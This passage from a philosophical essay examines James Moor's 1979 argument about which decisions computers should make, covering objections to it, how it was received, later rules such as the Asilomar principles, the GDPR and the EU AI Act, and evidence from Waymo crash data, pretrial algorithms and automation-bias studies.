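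Moor's best defense for keeping one absolute rule after rejecting three is that the instrumental view can't work without it. To test whether a computer should decide something, we ask whether the results would serve our values. If the computer has changed those values, we no longer know whether to judge by the old ones or the new ones. For example, a decision to put computers first would look terrible by our present values and excellent by the new ones.

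The defense doesn't cover every case, because some changes leave most of our values in place. Suppose a society cares about both truth and happiness but has never settled which comes first when they conflict. A computer might find a ranking that also saves lives and reduces suffering, and people could see that it was an improvement by values they already held. Moor's rule would still forbid the computer to impose it. He could say that the computer may propose the ranking as long as people make the decision, but then they might reject good advice. In the car case, he thought a similar drawback was a reason to take the decision away from people.

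A better instrumental reason for treating values differently is that a computer's mistake about them could be permanent. If driverless cars turn out to be dangerous, people can see the accidents and get rid of the cars, but if a computer changed what people cared about, they might no longer see anything to correct. That risk is a good reason to have a strict rule, even if it occasionally prevents an improvement.

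Moor says the ban would hardly limit computers, because our basic goals and values stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them. That is plausible for the values themselves but not for the priorities among them. A hospital that divides its budget between prolonging lives and relieving pain has to rank two of the values on Moor's list every year. If the ban includes choices like that, it covers a good deal of ordinary administration.

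*What machines shouldn't do* (2025) defends a wider ban, which covers delegating any evaluation to machines. One of its reasons, which resembles Moor's, is that machines that evaluate could change our values. Another is that nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates. Moor would reject the second, since he thinks we can judge such decisions by the reasons given for them.

It is also unclear whose values "our" refers to. Moor's list is general enough for nearly everyone to accept, but people who accept it can still disagree about how much happiness to give up for the truth. Computers are also usually used on behalf of a particular person or organization. Susienka gives the example of a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The bank may care more about avoiding defaults than about judging every applicant accurately, so it may turn away people who would have repaid. The computer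 hasn't chosen anyone's basic values, and it does what the bank wants, but the rejected applicants may not think it serves "our" ends.

### Whether values can stay out of a computer's decisions

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who works on computer ethics, doubts that people can follow Moor's rule. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), she suggests that we cannot keep the choice of values and goals from computers, because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined with computer decision making.

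Other recent work helps explain why someone might think so. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues that deciding involves ranking options, which presupposes values. Designers can supply some of these values, but they can't foresee every conflict between them. Susienka describes an example from February 2024, when Google released an image generator in its Gemini system. Google had added hidden instructions to make pictures of people more diverse, because earlier image generators had tended to produce offensive stereotypes. When someone asked for German soldiers in 1943, Gemini produced a racially diverse group. People at Google had chosen to promote diversity, but nobody there had decided that it should override historical accuracy, as it did in this case.

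The best reply to Johnson is that a computer can apply values without deciding what they should be. Samuel's checkers program gave some features of the board more weight than others, so in a sense it valued the features it weighted more heavily. But it valued them only because they helped it win, and Samuel had set that aim. Kuflik similarly says that computers' decisions merely implement more fundamental ones made by people.

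This reply is convincing for checkers, where the aim is precise. It is less convincing for a hospital computer told to "promote health", because that instruction doesn't specify how to weigh a longer life against a less painful one. Whatever the computer recommends will favor one or the other. If the computer also learns from experience, its priorities may drift away from anything its designers intended, and Moor told Kuflik that programs can evolve in this way.

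Moor can save his rule with his own distinction between the ability to make a decision and the power to make it. Computers will inevitably settle some questions of value in practice, as a junior doctor does when the hospital's policy is vague. But people can refuse to give computers the authority to settle those questions for good, and can look for the priorities implicit in a computer's decisions, argue about them and change them. The rule then survives Johnson's objection, but it requires much more work than Moor suggests, because telling the computer what we value at the start is no longer enough.

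### Who answers for the decision

Moor connects this work to responsibility. Computers of the kind he has in mind are not persons, so although they cause the results of their decisions, they are not morally or legally responsible for them. "One cannot sue a computer," he writes. A legislature could change the legal position by setting up a fund and letting people sue the fund for a computer's mistakes, much as they can sue a company. Moral responsibility is harder to give a computer. Kuflik says that accountable agents must be able to consider reasons they had overlooked, admit that their own were not good enough, apologize and try to make amends. MYCIN could explain its advice, but it could not do any of these things.

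Moor concludes that as long as a computer is making decisions, people have a duty to keep asking how competent it is and why, given our basic goals and values, it is better to use a computer than a person. He warns that strong pressures, such as economic incentives, can easily undermine this duty. If nobody asks, computers may end up making decisions that people should make. He adds that it would also be dehumanizing for people to make decisions that computers should make.

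Moor doesn't say who has to ask, which is a serious gap when many people share the work. The consultant Guy Pearce, quoted by Bonderud (2025) in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, says that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability." A programmer, a manager and a supplier could each reasonably assume that one of the others had checked the system.

A training text supposedly from the same year as Moor's paper starts from the same premise, that "a computer can never be held accountable," and reaches a much stricter conclusion, that computers must never make management decisions. Bonderud's article opens with the quoted words and credits them to a 1979 IBM training manual, but the evidence for this is thin. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) reports that someone found the page among their father's work papers and that a flood later destroyed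 it. IBM's archivists couldn't find a copy, although branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Willison believes the image first appeared online in February 2017. The page may well be genuine, but IBM's use of the quotation in 2025 doesn't confirm where it came from.

The argument works only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Moor rejects this, because people can delegate a decision and remain responsible for delegating it. If a manager lets a computer reorder stock and the warehouse runs out, her employer can still hold her to account. On Moor's view, a ban on computers making management decisions would be another dubious maxim, with exceptions wherever computers would serve our goals better.

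The ban does have one advantage over Moor's duty to ask questions. People under pressure would find the ban harder to evade. A manager who stands to save money can easily persuade herself that a computer is competent enough, but she can't easily pretend that it didn't make the decision. Moor could hardly object to such a rule in principle. He was willing to deny drivers an override because they might use it badly, and managers may also be bad at judging when to delegate.

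## How the paper was used, and how later rules and evidence compare

Deborah Johnson, who doubts that people can follow Moor's one remaining rule, reprinted his paper with John Snapper in their 1985 anthology *Ethical Issues in the Use of Computers*. A former philosophy professor who taught from the book in 1986 describes it in Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985*. Moor's paper came last in a part called "Issues of Responsibility", after articles mostly about legal liability. The professor quotes Moor's questions about a computer's competence and about why we should prefer it to a person, and remarks that we are still asking them.

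John Weckert's 2007 anthology reprinted the paper under the heading "What Computers Should Not Do". Weckert says he gave more space to neglected subjects, including this one, because he expected them to become more important. He presents Moor's paper as a reaction to Weizenbaum, which slightly understates its scope, since Moor answers Weizenbaum in about a page.

University teachers used the paper too. A 2001 computer science lecture slide from the University of Washington, titled *James Moor*, credits him with the "dubious" maxims. In *Philosophy of Computer Science*, Rapaport (2005) describes teaching a course at Buffalo in spring 2004 to just under fifty students. He made Moor's title one of his two questions about computer ethics because other courses and textbooks seldom covered that question. He paired the paper with one by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, who argue that computers should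 not make certain decisions because only people can be moral agents. The class also discussed an airline crash that happened because someone followed a human's decision instead of a computer's.

Rapaport summarizes Moor as holding that there are no decisions computers shouldn't make, at least while their record is better than ours. He adds that, for Moor, it's up to us to accept or reject what they decide. Neither claim is quite right. Moor would leave the choice of basic values to people no matter how good the computer's record is, and in his driving example he would stop people from rejecting the computer's decisions. Weckert also oversimplifies Moor's view when he summarizes it as saying that we ought to use a computer where it is more reliable. Moor's shoe example shows that reliability isn't enough to justify using one.

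An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports that Moor, Kuflik and the philosopher John Ladd all agree that people cannot responsibly hand over all responsibility to computers. They do, but they disagree about overrides. Ladd held that people must keep the ability to take back control wherever a computer error might be disastrous. Moor's imaginary cars are a counterexample to Ladd's rule as well, since errors on the road can kill.

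The encyclopedia later replaced this entry, and the new entry's bibliography omits the 1979 paper. It lists a 2006 paper in which Moor asks what it would take for a machine to be an ethical agent. In Moor's account, a cash machine built to be secure is ethical only in that its designers' values shaped it. Another machine might work out what is right from an ethical theory, and a "full" ethical agent could also justify its judgments much as a person can. Moor said it was an empirical question whether anyone could build a full ethical agent, which is the same attitude he took in 1979.

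The journal *Minds and Machines*, which Moor edited from 2001 to 2010 according to Dartmouth, published several articles about him after his death. researchr's *Journal: Minds and Machines* lists them in the second issue of 2025. They cover his work on privacy, emerging technologies and a theory he called just consequentialism. One of them, by Johnson, is about the 1979 paper. Johnson calls the paper groundbreaking and writes that she has thought about it a good deal since it appeared, especially in recent years because of AI.

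### The paper that became better known

In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), which Weckert calls the most influential paper in the field, Moor argues that computers keep giving people new abilities before anyone has decided how they should be used. He calls this a policy vacuum. Often people can't fill it just by applying an ethical theory, because they first have to work out what they are dealing with. To decide how the law should protect a computer program, for example, they need to know whether it is more like a text, which an author can copyright, or a process, which an inventor can patent.

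Moor argues that computers produce so many of these problems because they are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do anything that can be described in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. At first, people use computers for familiar jobs and ask how well the computers do them. Later, computers become part of the activity and change it, and people have to ask what the activity is for. Moor's example is the most recent US presidential election at the time, in which television networks used computers to project the winner while people were still voting in more than half the states. Besides asking how efficiently computers count votes, people now had to ask what a fair election is, and whether some voters should know the outcome before they vote.

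This complicates the 1979 paper, because measuring a computer's competence requires a settled idea of its job, and using the computer may change that idea. A computer could count every vote correctly and still affect how many people vote. Moor can still apply his instrumental test, but he has to apply it to the changed election as a whole and repeat it as the election keeps changing.

The 1985 paper also supports Johnson's objection that computers' decisions involve values. In it, Moor warns about values hidden in programs and describes an airline reservation system that favored the flights of the airline that built it. Travel agents who relied on the system served the airline's interests, perhaps unknowingly. It steered customers according to a preference they hadn't agreed to, even though nobody had asked a computer to choose anyone's values.

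### Later rules on delegating decisions

Researchers and lawmakers have since written rules that address some of the same questions as Moor's 1979 paper. There is no sign that any of the rules described here came from the paper, so their similarities to it aren't evidence of influence.

One of the 23 Asilomar principles, guidelines that AI researchers and others drew up in 2017, comes closest to Moor's position. It holds that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and that the systems should pursue objectives people have chosen. Like Moor, its drafters allow computers to make decisions but leave the choice of goals to people. Moor also discusses evidence of competence, which the drafters don't mention.

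Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked several experts about the principle. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene found it unclear what would count as breaking it, because people build AI systems and so in some sense delegate everything the systems decide. He thought the point was that people should delegate knowingly. In his view, people don't need to decide where a walking robot puts each foot, as long as they have chosen to leave that to the robot.

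Greene also saw a problem with more flexible machines. When you tell an employee to solve a problem, you don't add that he mustn't murder anyone or spend all the company's money, because you assume he knows. With a machine, Greene asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" This is a practical version of Johnson's worry, and the Asilomar principle doesn't resolve it.

European law is more specific. As the law firm Fieldfisher explains, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. A company may still automate such a decision if, for instance, the person explicitly consents or a contract makes it necessary. The person can then usually contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

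This resembles the third maxim Moor rejected, that computers should never make decisions people cannot override. But the law has exceptions, unlike the maxim, which is a flat ban. The law also gives the right to the person the decision is about, whereas Moor was thinking of drivers who might take the wheel. Contesting a refused loan doesn't endanger anyone, and there is time to review the case. Moor's driving example therefore gives little reason to object to Article 22.

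The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closer still to the third maxim. Its Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, stop the system, understand its limits, and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. Under the 2024 text, this requirement would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to 16 months.

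Moor would probably dislike requiring an override without first finding out whether it helps. But the Act also addresses who has to keep asking questions about the computer, which he left open. It requires an organization that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't settle his own example, because it leaves most of the rules for cars to separate legislation.

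Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI therapy. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy there, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapy with clients. They can use AI for paperwork and to draft treatment plans, if a professional reviews and approves the plans. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The ban doesn't match any of Moor's three maxims, because it applies whether or not people want to do the work, do it better or can override the machine. It is much closer to Weizenbaum's view of psychiatric judgments.

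On Moor's view, the legislators should have asked how competent the computers were and what clients would otherwise get. Some evidence comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot from Moor's own university, Dartmouth, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, or at high risk of them. Among those with depression who used it for four weeks, symptoms fell by 51% on average, significantly more than in a group waiting for access.

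That is encouraging, but the trial compared the chatbot with waiting, not with a therapist, and staff monitored the conversations. The result also may not hold for the many chatbots that nobody has tested. A ban is easier to defend if regulators can't tell good chatbots from bad ones, and Moor would presumably accept a temporary ban until they were tested, but the Illinois law has no exception for chatbots that do well in testing.

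### How much better the computer has to be

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli and co-authors (2019) propose a middle course between a ban and Moor's case-by-case approach. They worry that people who supervise a computer become complacent or rely on it too much. They conclude that, except in special circumstances, people should not use algorithmic tools for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless the tools are significantly "better than human" at the task.

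The reasoning is clearest for a tool that is about as good as a person. Its supervisors may stop paying attention when failures are rare, as Kuflik also warned, and miss its mistakes. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is to have people just sit there because the system works 99% of the time. If a tool is much better than people, complacency matters less, because the results would be good even if nobody watched.

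This rule is stricter than Moor's second maxim, which only rules out computers that are worse than people. Some of his objections don't apply to it because it covers only serious decisions. For example, it would still allow computers to spare factory workers a boring job if a mistake would do little harm. His example of a long space voyage is harder to answer, since the decisions are safety-critical and the work is dangerous for people. The rule's exception for special circumstances might cover that case.

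### Driverless cars

In 1979 Moor had to ask his readers to suppose that computers drove more safely than people. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined whether they do by comparing the crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, covers the miles the taxis drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through the end of January 2025.

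The taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. In an earlier paper covering 7.1 million miles, the same group reported 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for the taxis and 2.8 for human drivers.

The researchers work for Waymo, though they relied on crash reports that the company has to file with the US government. Serious crashes are rare, so the 85% figure is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%. The study also left out freeways, and none of the four cities has much snow.

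The taxis' 56.7 million miles are too few to show much about deaths, which were central to Moor's example. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.26 per 100 million miles, so ordinary drivers would be involved in about 0.7 deaths over the same distance (0.567 × 1.26). Even if the taxis had been involved in no deaths, that would be weak evidence that they were less deadly.

Even with these limits, the figures make the first half of Moor's example look realistic, at least for one company's cars in those cities. They don't test the second half, in which accidents soar when people override the computer. Passengers can ask a Waymo taxi to pull over, but they can't take the wheel, so there are no passenger overrides to count.

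People can still take the cars off the road. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a competitor, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Passengers had no override, but the state exercised what Kuflik calls background oversight when it suspended Cruise's permits later that month.

### Judges and doctors who can say no

Evidence about overrides has to come from other decisions. Many American courts give judges an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial, and the judges are free to ignore it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies what happens when judges ignore it.

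This is difficult to measure, because nobody can find out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have missed court or committed a crime. But cases reach judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants, and lenient judges release people whom strict ones would have kept in jail. The researchers used these differences to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

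When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and were fairer too. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have, and to overreact less to striking events.

For most of these judges, overriding the algorithm made results worse, as Moor feared it would in cars. But abolishing overrides would also stop the judges who improve on the algorithm. It would make more sense to find out which judges those are, or what they notice, and limit overrides accordingly. The study also measures accuracy by the defendants' later conduct, so it can't establish how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail who hasn't been convicted. Moor would want people to decide that.

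Doctors show the opposite weakness. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked. They saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

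The radiologists were all free to reject the bad suggestions, but often they didn't. So a rule that people must always be able to override a computer may protect patients much less than it appears to. Moor argued that an override can do harm, but he didn't consider that people might fail to use it. The experiment is small, and radiologists might be more careful with real patients. It also differs from the emergencies Kuflik had in mind, because a wrong rating on a mammogram is much harder to spot than the obvious computer mistakes in those cases.
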